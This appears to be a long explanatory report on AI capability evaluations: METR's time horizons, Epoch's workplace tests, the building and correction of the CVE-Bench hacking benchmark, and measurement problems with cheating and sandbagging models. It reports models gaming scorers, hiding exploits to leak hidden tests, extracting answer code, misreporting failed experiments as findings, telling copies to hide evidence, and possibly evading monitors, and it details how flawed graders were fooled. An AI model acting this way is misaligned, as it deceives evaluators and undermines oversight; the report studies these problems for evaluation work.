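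A time horizon also depends on which people are timed. METR's baseliners are skilled, but they have never seen the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a two-hour horizon would equal 7 to 24 minutes of work by someone who knows the code. The ratio is probably smaller for HCAST, because METR designed those tasks to need little background.

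METR accepts this objection and includes it in the definition, recommending that a two-hour task be thought of as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. That is reasonable, but headlines about the latest horizon rarely mention this qualification.

### Clean tasks and automatic scoring

HCAST tasks are unusually tidy. The instructions are complete, a script checks the result, nobody else is involved, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or a limited resource that the model could waste. The average was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. They judged that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

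Among tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. This shows fairly clearly that models do worse on messier tasks, but the trend can't be extrapolated to a task like writing a research paper, because it would soon predict success rates below zero. METR also picked the 16 messiness factors partly because it expected them to make tasks harder for models.

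Automatic scoring is a separate problem, because a script can check only what someone thought to write into it. For its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a set of 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects, which had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. METR scored the model's code first with the maintainers' own tests, which the model could not see, and then by reading it to judge whether a maintainer could accept it unchanged.

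The code passed the tests 38% of the time, which is reasonably consistent with the model's time horizon of about an hour. METR then read 15 of the submissions and found that none was usable without further work. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix these four, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the whole job.

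This is a small study of an old model. With 15 submissions and no successes, the true rate of usable code could still have been as high as 18%, and four cases are very little evidence about code that passes the tests. METR used a basic harness, and both projects have stricter standards than most software does. The repair times are METR's own rough guesses. Models have improved enormously since then, so the 38% and 0% figures are only of historical interest, but there may well still be a gap between passing a test and doing the job.

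### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

More recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work that November. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of overall capability.

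In an October round with earlier models, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch graded the output against a list of requirements that it would apply to a person's work.

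The top models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count this as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of the results if an employee had submitted it. The unmet requirements may also be the hardest, since the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks that required judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. An experienced researcher would have rejected this work, but a script that checked only for a finished experiment and a written conclusion would have passed it.

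Expert grading has its own drawbacks. Epoch's eleven tasks, with one attempt each, are a tiny sample next to METR's 228 tasks with several attempts each. A single employer supplied both the tasks and the standard, and it is harder for an outsider to check whether work is "fit for Epoch to publish" than whether it passed a test. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing the task is sensible if the aim is to find what models still cannot do, but it means that the average understates how much of Epoch's work they can handle.

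METR's tests are therefore much better for tracking how quickly models improve at well-specified technical work, while Epoch's come closer to showing whether an employer can hand a job over to AI. METR would probably agree. It says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, because most work depends on background knowledge, other people and goals that no script can score.

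### Why METR trusts the trend more than the level

METR's broader defence is that the horizon's growth rate matters more than its exact length. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If every horizon were half as long as METR estimates, models would reach any given horizon one doubling, or about seven months, later. Even a tenfold overestimate would mean a delay of only a little over three doublings, or about two years.

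This works only if the error stays the same over time, and it might not. Developers increasingly train models on problems that a computer can mark, so models may improve faster on METR's kind of task than on work that needs human judgement. In that case the trend is too steep as well. Kwa and colleagues tested for a similar effect by splitting their tasks into messier and cleaner halves. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. This suggests that messiness does not distort the trend, but a script scored every task in both halves, so the comparison cannot show whether automatic scoring overstates the ability of newer models more than that of older ones.

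Models are outgrowing the tasks, which is a more pressing problem. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. Cheating by models has since made the newest estimates even harder to interpret.

Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them takes many hours of skilled work. Suppose METR wanted 30 tasks of 40 hours each, with three successful human attempts at each. If half of all attempts fail, and failures take as long as successes, METR would need 180 attempts and 7,200 hours of work. That is nearly three times the 2,529 hours used in the original paper.

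## CVE-Bench: how a hacking test was built, corrected and saturated

CVE-Bench is a web-hacking test that EquiStamp lists among its projects, although the paper on it does not name the firm. Daniel Kang's group released it in March 2025, with help from the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI). At the time, the best set-up the researchers tried exploited about one flaw in eight without hints. By February 2026, OpenAI was reporting a score of 90%. Most of that rise probably reflects better models, but OpenAI used an early version of the test that sometimes counted failed attacks as successes.

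### Forty flaws in working software

Earlier hacking tests mostly used artificial puzzles or ad hoc selections of vulnerabilities. Some results suggested that AI could exploit 60% of real-world vulnerabilities, but Zhu and colleagues distrusted that figure because the vulnerabilities tested were unrepresentative. They wanted to choose their sample by fixed rules instead.

Zhu and colleagues drew the flaws in CVE-Bench from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of known software flaws. Each flaw has a CVE number (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) and a severity score out of 10. They considered every flaw published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and kept those in free, open-source web applications with a severity of at least 9.0, which counts as critical. They then left out any they could not reproduce. Forty remained, including 12 in content-management systems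 such as WordPress and 7 in AI software. The last exclusion was unavoidable, but it may have made the set easier than the catalogue as a whole.

For each flaw, the researchers set up an isolated copy of the vulnerable application, broke into it themselves, and kept the working attack as a reference solution. Without this solution, a model's failure could mean either that it lacked the skill or that the task was impossible.

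Scoring is harder for a break-in than for a repair, because an attacker can do damage in many ways. Zhu and colleagues defined eight goals, such as making the site stop responding or turning an ordinary account into an administrator's. The model passes if it achieves any of them, whether or not it follows the reference solution. A scoring program that runs alongside the application checks for each goal, for example by trying to load the home page. With several goals, the test misses fewer successful attacks, but each goal needs its own check, and any check can be wrong.

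The model gets one of two levels of information. In the zero-day setting, it receives the application's address and the list of goals, as if nobody had yet discovered the flaw. In the one-day setting, it also receives the flaw's public description, which a real attacker could read soon after publication.

### The first results

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in three harnesses. It had five attempts at each task, with up to 30 rounds of action per attempt. At best, it solved 13% of the 40 tasks (about 5) in the zero-day setting and 25% (about 10) in the one-day setting. A full run cost less than $100.

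These scores count a task as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* at 20%, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success. A score from five attempts can therefore be much higher than a score from one, so comparing the two directly would be a mistake.

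The choice of harness already made a large difference to scores. A harness that other researchers had designed for hacking puzzles scored as low as 2.5%, or one task. Unlike those puzzles, which have a clear target, these applications required the model to explore first and work out which attacks might be feasible. Of the two better harnesses, one split the work among specialised agents and the other made the model criticise its own plans.

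Sometimes the model succeeded in a way the researchers had not planned. In a payroll application, it received a description of one flaw but got in through an easier one in the login form. A test of hacking ability should probably count this because it is a real break-in, but a score of 25% then does not show that the model could exploit a quarter of the flaws on the list.

### Passing without breaking in

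Later in 2025, Kang's group and a wider set of collaborators examined how often tests of this kind go wrong. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, proposed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers tests where a model acts over many steps instead of just answering a question. The checklist has two main conditions:

- Task validity: a model can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the test is meant to measure. A shortcut breaks this condition, and so does an impossible task.
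- Outcome validity: the scoring reports a success if, and only if, the model has completed the task.

The researchers applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. In the airline section of τ-bench, a customer-service test, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to refuse and leave the booking alone, so a program that does nothing passes all of them and scores 38%, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o. Errors can also lower scores. In one section of OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of 46 tasks had stopped working because the websites they relied on had changed.

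The group then examined its own benchmark and found two serious faults. The first concerned attacks that infer a database's contents from its response time. The scoring program looked in the database's log for the command that causes a delay, but did not check that the database had run it, so a model could pass by putting the command somewhere it would never run. According to Zhu and colleagues, this inflated scores by 32.5%.

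The second fault affected attacks that trick the application into contacting a forbidden server. The scoring program checked only that something had contacted the server, so the model could pass by contacting it directly. The researchers noticed because an agent based on GPT-4o kept passing a task that should have been too hard for it. After they closed the shortcut, success rates fell by up to 10%.

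These percentages do not fit the number of tasks. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, reports that the first correction affected nine of the 40 tasks and the second affected three, so the corrections could lower a score on the full benchmark by at most 22.5 and 7.5 percentage points. The checklist paper describes the reduction as absolute, so relative percentages do not explain the mismatch. Perhaps the researchers calculated the rates on a subset of the tasks, or one of the counts is wrong. The faults were serious in either case, because a model could have passed up to 12 tasks without the skill they were meant to test.

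### Versions 2.0 and 2.1

Version 2.0 corrected both faults. The model now has to extract data from a particular column in the database attacks, and the forbidden server accepts traffic only from the application. Zhu and colleagues also repaired two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success and one that let anyone open the administrator's page without a password. They fixed a further problem that had made some results depend on whether the application or the scoring program started first.

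Another change dealt with contamination. The secrets a model has to steal had been fixed text in the benchmark's public code, so they might be in a newer model's training data. Version 2.0 generates them when the test starts. The researchers also keep some of their reference solutions private. Neither measure hides the flaws, which have been public since 2024 along with their descriptions and, in many cases, their repairs. If a model learned about a flaw in training, it is not really being tested in the zero-day setting, even if its instructions contain no hint.

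In January 2026, Zhu and colleagues released version 2.1, which changed one of the eight goals. A model can no longer meet that goal by uploading a file to the server. It has to run its own code there, which is usually a more serious breach.

Several versions are therefore in circulation. Inspect Evals' *CVEBench*, a copy for the Inspect framework, branched off from an early version and lacks some of the later changes. By default, it runs a single task in the one-day setting and stops after 50 messages. A "CVE-Bench score" is hard to interpret without the version, setting and number of tasks.

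### What OpenAI's 90% meant

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on version 1.0 of CVE-Bench and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 87%. OpenAI used the zero-day setting, without access to the applications' source code. It ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because it had trouble moving the rest to its own systems. Each task got three attempts, and the score is the average success rate of a single attempt, which is stricter than counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

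Version 1.0 contains the faults that version 2.0 corrected, and OpenAI does not mention repairing them. In the worst case, correcting for them would lower the 90% score to about 55%. Three attempts at each of 34 tasks make 102 attempts, of which about 92 passed. If the 34 included all 12 tasks with the two main faults, and all 36 attempts at those tasks were false passes, only 56 real passes would remain. The true figure is probably much closer to 90%, since a model this capable would have solved many of those tasks properly. Even 55% would be far above GPT-4o's 13%.

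The small gap between the two Codex models may have affected OpenAI's decision to apply extra safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, the level that brings those safeguards. OpenAI used three tests for this decision, with CVE-Bench as the measure of consistency. It said that GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough, while GPT-5.3-Codex passed the thresholds on all three tests. If OpenAI judged consistency by CVE-Bench alone, the threshold lay between the two models' scores of 87% and 90%. That is a difference of about three attempts out of 102, which chance alone could easily produce. OpenAI called the two scores comparable and said it was applying the safeguards as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model had reached the High level.

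OpenAI also cautioned that the test's coverage is limited. Its security experts considered the flaws relatively straightforward, and flaws in web applications matter less for large-scale attacks than flaws in operating systems. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, which reports tests of the same model for OpenAI, supports this caution. Irregular found the model strong on short, well-defined tasks, scoring 86% on network attacks and 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On long scenarios, the model lost track of its reasoning between stages and did not adapt when an early assumption turned out to be wrong. It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of such scenarios.

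### The same model in a different harness

Scores on the corrected benchmark can look surprisingly low. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four Chinese models on all 40 tasks in version 2.1. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in the zero-day setting.

| Model | Simple harness, one attempt | Simple harness, 16 attempts | Team of agents, four attempts | Self-revising harness, up to 16 attempts |
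|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.0% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 18.3% | 20.0% | 35.0% | 37.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.4% | 17.5% | 20.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.7% | 15.0% | 22.5% | 32.5% |

In the self-revising harness, the model analyzes its failed attempts and rewrites its own instructions and tools before trying again. Kimi-K2.5 scored nearly twice as high with this harness as it did with 16 attempts in the simple harness.

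Repeating the same approach helped very little. If Kimi-K2.5 had an 18.3% chance on every task, the formula above predicts that 16 attempts would solve 96% of tasks at least once. It actually solved eight of the 40 tasks (20%), so it must have solved those eight on nearly every attempt. An evaluator who saw only the simple harness might reasonably have concluded that the model had reached its limit, even though a better harness would have let it solve seven more tasks.

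The gap between these numbers and OpenAI's 90% can't all be credited to the models, because the benchmark version, tasks, harness and number of attempts also differ. Irregular's results are hard to compare for a similar reason. GPT-5.2 solved all of Irregular's network challenges and the newer GPT-5.3-Codex only 86%, but GPT-5.2 ran in Irregular's own harness and GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's, so the older model may not have been better.

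### Why a larger budget raises the score

Letting a model work for longer is different from letting it start again. The best evidence on this comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which found the improvement of up to 59% mentioned earlier. AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, one requiring a 32-step attack on a company and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the company attack, and Claude Opus 4.6, released about a year and a half later, completed an average of 9.8.

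Performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps. Suppose a model completes 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 59% more, or 15.9, with 100 million. With a budget of *B* tokens, the expected number of steps is then

steps = 10 + 5.9 × log₁₀(*B* / 10 million)

Every doubling of the token budget adds about 1.8 steps. If the trend continued, a billion tokens would bring the model to nearly 22 steps. The gains have to level off eventually, because there are only 32 steps, but AISI saw no sign of this at 100 million tokens.

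A score that still rises with the token budget is a lower bound, because any success within the first 10 million tokens of a run also counts when the budget is 100 million. A failure shows only that the model had not finished when the evaluator stopped it. This argument assumes that the successes are real, so it does not show that the 90% on CVE-Bench is a lower bound. A faulty scoring program can raise a score on the same test where a tight budget lowers it.

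Small budgets also hide progress. AISI and Irregular ran a set of private hacking tasks with growing budgets, and AISI reported that newer models kept improving at high budgets while older ones gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only with the larger budgets. Giving an old and a new model the same small budget is fair in one sense, but it will probably understate the gap between them.

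AISI nevertheless limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it estimates their time horizons on cyber tasks. AISI explains that without the limit, the models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The limit is sensible for tracking a trend, but not for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

### When a test is full

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. By early 2026, OpenAI's strongest models had saturated at least version 1.0 of CVE-Bench. A score of 90% leaves only about three and a half of the 34 tasks unsolved, and some of those failures may come from flaws in the test. *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap* (Bulanek, 2026) reports that on several tasks the scoring program crashed and the harness recorded the crash as a failed attack. Bulanek has an interest in this finding because he runs a company whose agent lost points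 this way, but anyone running the benchmark can check for such crashes.

Developers still use CVE-Bench. OpenAI included it in its tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has a section on it. A saturated test can be useful for testing smaller models or confirming that a new model has not become worse, but it cannot show how much the best models have improved.

Making the test bigger does not prevent saturation for long. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, almost 40 times as many as CVE-Bench. depthfirst, which was launching a rival benchmark, reported in *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026) that by August leading systems were close to the maximum score on CyberGym's main task, reproducing a known flaw from a description. Adding tasks makes a score more precise, but models will master them just as soon if they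 are no harder.

Another option is to give credit for partial progress. ExploitBench, created by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Epoch AI describes the scoring as a ladder that starts with reaching the vulnerable code and ends with taking full control, so two models that both fail to take control can still get different scores. But all of these flaws have already been fixed, so the risk of contamination remains.

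Asking a model to find new vulnerabilities avoids contamination, because it can't have memorised a flaw that nobody has found. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview this way. However, nobody knows how many flaws there were to find, so the result is a count with no known maximum. The test is also hard to repeat with the next model, because the software's developers will have fixed whatever the first one found.

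A fixed set of unpublished flaws would combine the advantages of both approaches, and someone has asked EquiStamp to build one. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Canal described a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that he did not name. Models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. Canal said that to do this responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices.

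A test with 40 such flaws, as many as CVE-Bench has, would therefore cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone had written a task. The $192,000 that EquiStamp had saved in 2025 would have bought three at most. The firm would also have to replace any flaw it reported to the software's makers, because they would repair and publish it. Keeping a flaw secret to preserve the test would leave the software's users exposed.

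Canal said that one frontier AI company dismissed the problem, telling him that its model could use the open internet as an "exploit finder" and discover new flaws by itself. That would save the purchase price, but a model that tried its attacks on live websites would be breaking into systems whose owners had not agreed to be tested.

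## GPT-5.6 Sol: a capability test distorted by cheating

Faults in CVE-Bench let models pass without breaking into anything. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested before release, exploited similar faults so often that METR could not determine how capable it was. From the same runs, METR calculated 50% time horizons of about 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. METR trusted none of these figures, but still concluded in June 2026 that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

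### What OpenAI supplied

For the evaluation, which took place under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI gave METR:

- the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards
- access to the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited text of its reasoning
- a guide for outside assessors on setting up the Codex harness
- updated answers to the main claims in a questionnaire from METR's pilot risk assessment earlier that year.

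OpenAI also shared the model's scores on other benchmarks and described incidents from internal use. The raw reasoning is especially useful for detecting cheating. When a list of commands shows that a model opened a file containing the answers, its reasoning may show whether it was looking for them.

### How METR detects cheating

METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to score its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Both are hard to explain as misunderstandings of the instructions.

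METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide the scores. Reviewers may mistake an unusual but legitimate solution for an exploit, and an exploit that nobody notices counts as a success.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested in its ReAct harness, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. METR does not give the rate, and it warns that the harness's prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. For example, an instruction to "make all the tests pass" might encourage more cheating than a request to fix the program. The high rate may therefore be partly due to METR's set-up, although earlier models cheated less in the same harness.

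### Three estimates from the same runs

| How METR treats cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. With horizons doubling every 131 days, the choice of scoring rule matters as much as 20 months of progress. Errors in the human times matter much less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

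The confidence intervals cannot show which rule to use, because each was calculated on the assumption that its own rule is correct. The upper end of 11,400 hours is also not a credible measurement, since it equals more than five years of full-time work and METR considers the test unreliable above 16 hours.

### Why a few long tasks matter so much

A small invented example shows how the estimates can end up so far apart. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of 25 tasks, with these results:

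| Time the task takes a person | Tasks | Honest passes | Passes by cheating | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 16 hours | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If the three cheats count as failures, the model passed one of the five longest tasks. The logistic curve that best fits these results falls from a 92% chance of success on 1-hour tasks to 24% on 16-hour tasks. It crosses 50% at 6.6 hours, which is the model's time horizon. If the evaluator leaves the cheats out, the model passed one of the remaining two tasks, and the horizon is 12.5 hours.

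If the cheats count as successes, the model passed four of the five, a higher rate than on the 4-hour tasks. The best-fitting curve is then almost flat. It predicts a 71% chance of success at 16 hours and doesn't fall to 50% until about 265 hours, far beyond the longest task. Rescoring only three of the 25 results makes the horizon 40 times as long.

Excluding the cheating attempts also makes the estimate very fragile, because only two results remain at 16 hours. If the one honest pass had been a failure, the horizon would be 5.7 hours, and if the one failure had been a pass, it would be about 1,500 hours. METR had the same problem on a larger scale, because excluding GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, presumably because the model had cheated every time it tried them.

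METR's usual rule is sensitive too, because it depends on the reviewers catching every cheat. If they had counted one of the three cheats in the example as an honest pass, the horizon would have been about 10 hours instead of 6.6.

### Should cheating count as failure?

The best argument for METR's usual rule is that the model did not do the task. Someone who asks for faster code and gets a program that fools the timer still has no faster code to use. METR also applied this rule to earlier models, so changing it for one model would spoil the comparison with them.

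But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. If two models are equally skilled, the usual rule gives a shorter horizon to the one that cheats more often, so the result reflects propensity to cheat as well as capability. This is awkward for a safety test, because a model could appear less dangerous by misbehaving more. If a developer later trained the cheating away, the model might turn out to be more capable than the test suggested.

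Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids having to guess what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. METR treats baseliners who secretly use AI the same way. Exclusion would work well if models cheated at random, but they probably cheat more on tasks they can't solve. Successes would then be overrepresented in the remaining attempts, and the estimated horizon would be too long.

METR measures a task's length by how long people take to solve it honestly. If a task takes 16 hours to solve and 20 minutes to exploit, a model that exploits it has done something closer to a 20-minute task. The 270-hour figure, which counts cheats as successes, therefore doesn't measure either software engineering or hacking. Finding hidden code or hiding an exploit in a submission still takes skill, and an evaluator worried about a model escaping its restrictions should care about that skill.

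For a public comparison of models, the usual rule seems the least bad option, as long as the evaluator reports how much the result depends on it. For a safety decision, it would be wiser to treat 11.3 hours as a cautious estimate of the model's ability and look for evidence of how much higher that ability might be.

The most direct way to get such evidence is to close the loopholes, clarify the rules and rerun the affected tasks. This would replace a dispute about scoring with actual passes and failures. However, a capable model may find new loopholes in the repaired tasks, and METR would have to rerun older models on them to keep the comparison fair. This would also take time, since a full evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks even without repairs.

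### What METR concluded without a reliable figure

METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It did not think the model would enable fully automated AI research and development, or that it had reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

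The benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities also supported this conclusion. Both are reasonable evidence, but relying on them makes the conclusion less independent than it looks. OpenAI had an interest in how the benchmark scores came out. The trend makes a sudden jump unlikely but can't rule one out, and detecting a jump is one of the main reasons to test a new model.

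METR had relied more on the time horizon in earlier evaluations. When it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Even the top of that range was less than a working day, which helped METR argue that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the interval under the usual rule extended to a full working week, and the other estimates went much further.

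Later results make the highest estimate look implausible. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update found recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. It would be strange if the older GPT-5.6 Sol had been so far ahead. Different tasks and scoring could explain some of the gap, but METR's judgement in June seems to have been about right.

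For the update, METR also tested models on work that a script cannot easily score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tasks like this leave less room to exploit a scoring program, but they need expert judges and take longer to mark.

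### From GPT-5.4 to Claude Opus 5.5

METR had the same problem on a smaller scale in April with GPT-5.4, whose horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when cheating was counted as failure. (*GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-written news item by Smith, gives the lower figure as 5.7 hours.) Both estimates are within the range that METR's tasks can measure, so a reader who knows the scoring rule can interpret either one, unlike the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

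The difficulty with the early version of Claude Mythos Preview was a shortage of long tasks. METR put its time horizon at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of the test. This result rules out a much weaker model but gives little indication of how much stronger the model might be. The intervals around time-horizon estimates had already become very wide before then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the estimate of about 12 hours literally.

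Fixing the cheating would therefore not have been enough to measure GPT-5.6 Sol well. Earlier that June, METR (2026) ran another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities. From the trend and a little information from Anthropic, METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar way, but it did not blame cheating for the uncertainty about Mythos 5.

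By September, METR was taking a different approach. For its preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks and had access to the model for 10 business days. One task was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another tested the model's reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model.

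These questions are closer than the length of a software task to the risk that METR cares about. They are also harder for outsiders to answer, because the speed of research depends on how people at the company use the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its researchers and engineers, that its internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing produced consistent findings. Five tasks could support that conclusion but could not establish it without information from Anthropic.

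METR had relied on the developer even more heavily for Claude Mythos 5.1 earlier that month. METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic staff member and background information about earlier models, and used its own tests as a supplement. This evidence gives an evaluator a broader picture than a few tasks can, but undetected cheating in the developer's benchmark runs may make the evaluator's assessment wrong too.

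### Can visible misbehaviour be reassuring?

METR focused its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on capability because it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control with current models. It also noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI's reports included attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence, and a higher rate of attempts to deceive people or get around restrictions.

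METR found this partly reassuring. It argued that if OpenAI can detect these faults and is willing to report them, it would probably also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematically seeking power or pretending to share its developers' aims during training. METR gave OpenAI credit for monitoring its internal use of the model extensively, sharing incidents, and deciding not to train against the chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning and cheat anyway.

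The argument is sound on openness, since a company that wanted to hide its model's faults would not have sent METR a list of them. It is weaker on detection, because a model trying to deceive its developer over months would have every reason to avoid the obvious traces that copying a hidden answer leaves. OpenAI caught some attempts at concealment, which is encouraging, but nobody knows how many it missed. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities.

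METR acknowledges that it might become more worried if later models show far fewer faults, because training could have taught them to evade the monitors. This concern is realistic because GPT-5.6 Sol already showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

As an invented example, suppose that before any monitoring, a new model has a 60% chance of misbehaving openly, a 30% chance of behaving well, and a 10% chance of misbehaving in ways the monitors miss. The monitors then find almost nothing. An openly misbehaving model would produce such a clean record only one time in ten, but a well-behaved model and a secretive one would both always produce it. By Bayes' rule, the chance of good behaviour rises from 30% to 65%, so the clean record is good news overall. But the chance of hidden misbehaviour, the outcome METR fears most, also rises, from 10% to 22%.

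The two explanations are hard to tell apart for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model scored better than any previous model on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. It was also much less likely than recent models to act outside the boundaries it had been given. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic's training improved its behaviour. But a model that had become better at recognising simulations could also score well, and METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5 did not assess alignment.

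METR believes that testing a model before release cannot show whether training has made it better behaved or only better at evading the monitors. An evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

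## GPT-5.5: testing whether a model deliberately underperforms

GPT-5.6 Sol raised its scores by cheating. A model can also sandbag, which means deliberately scoring lower than it could. This may be worse in a safety test, because a developer who trusts the low score may release the model without the safeguards it needs.

Apollo Research specialises in testing for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developer does not share. It tested GPT-5.5 for the system card that OpenAI published in April 2026. Apollo saw no sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but in about half the samples of one test, the model's reasoning included the suspicion that its honesty was being tested.

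### How to catch a model holding back

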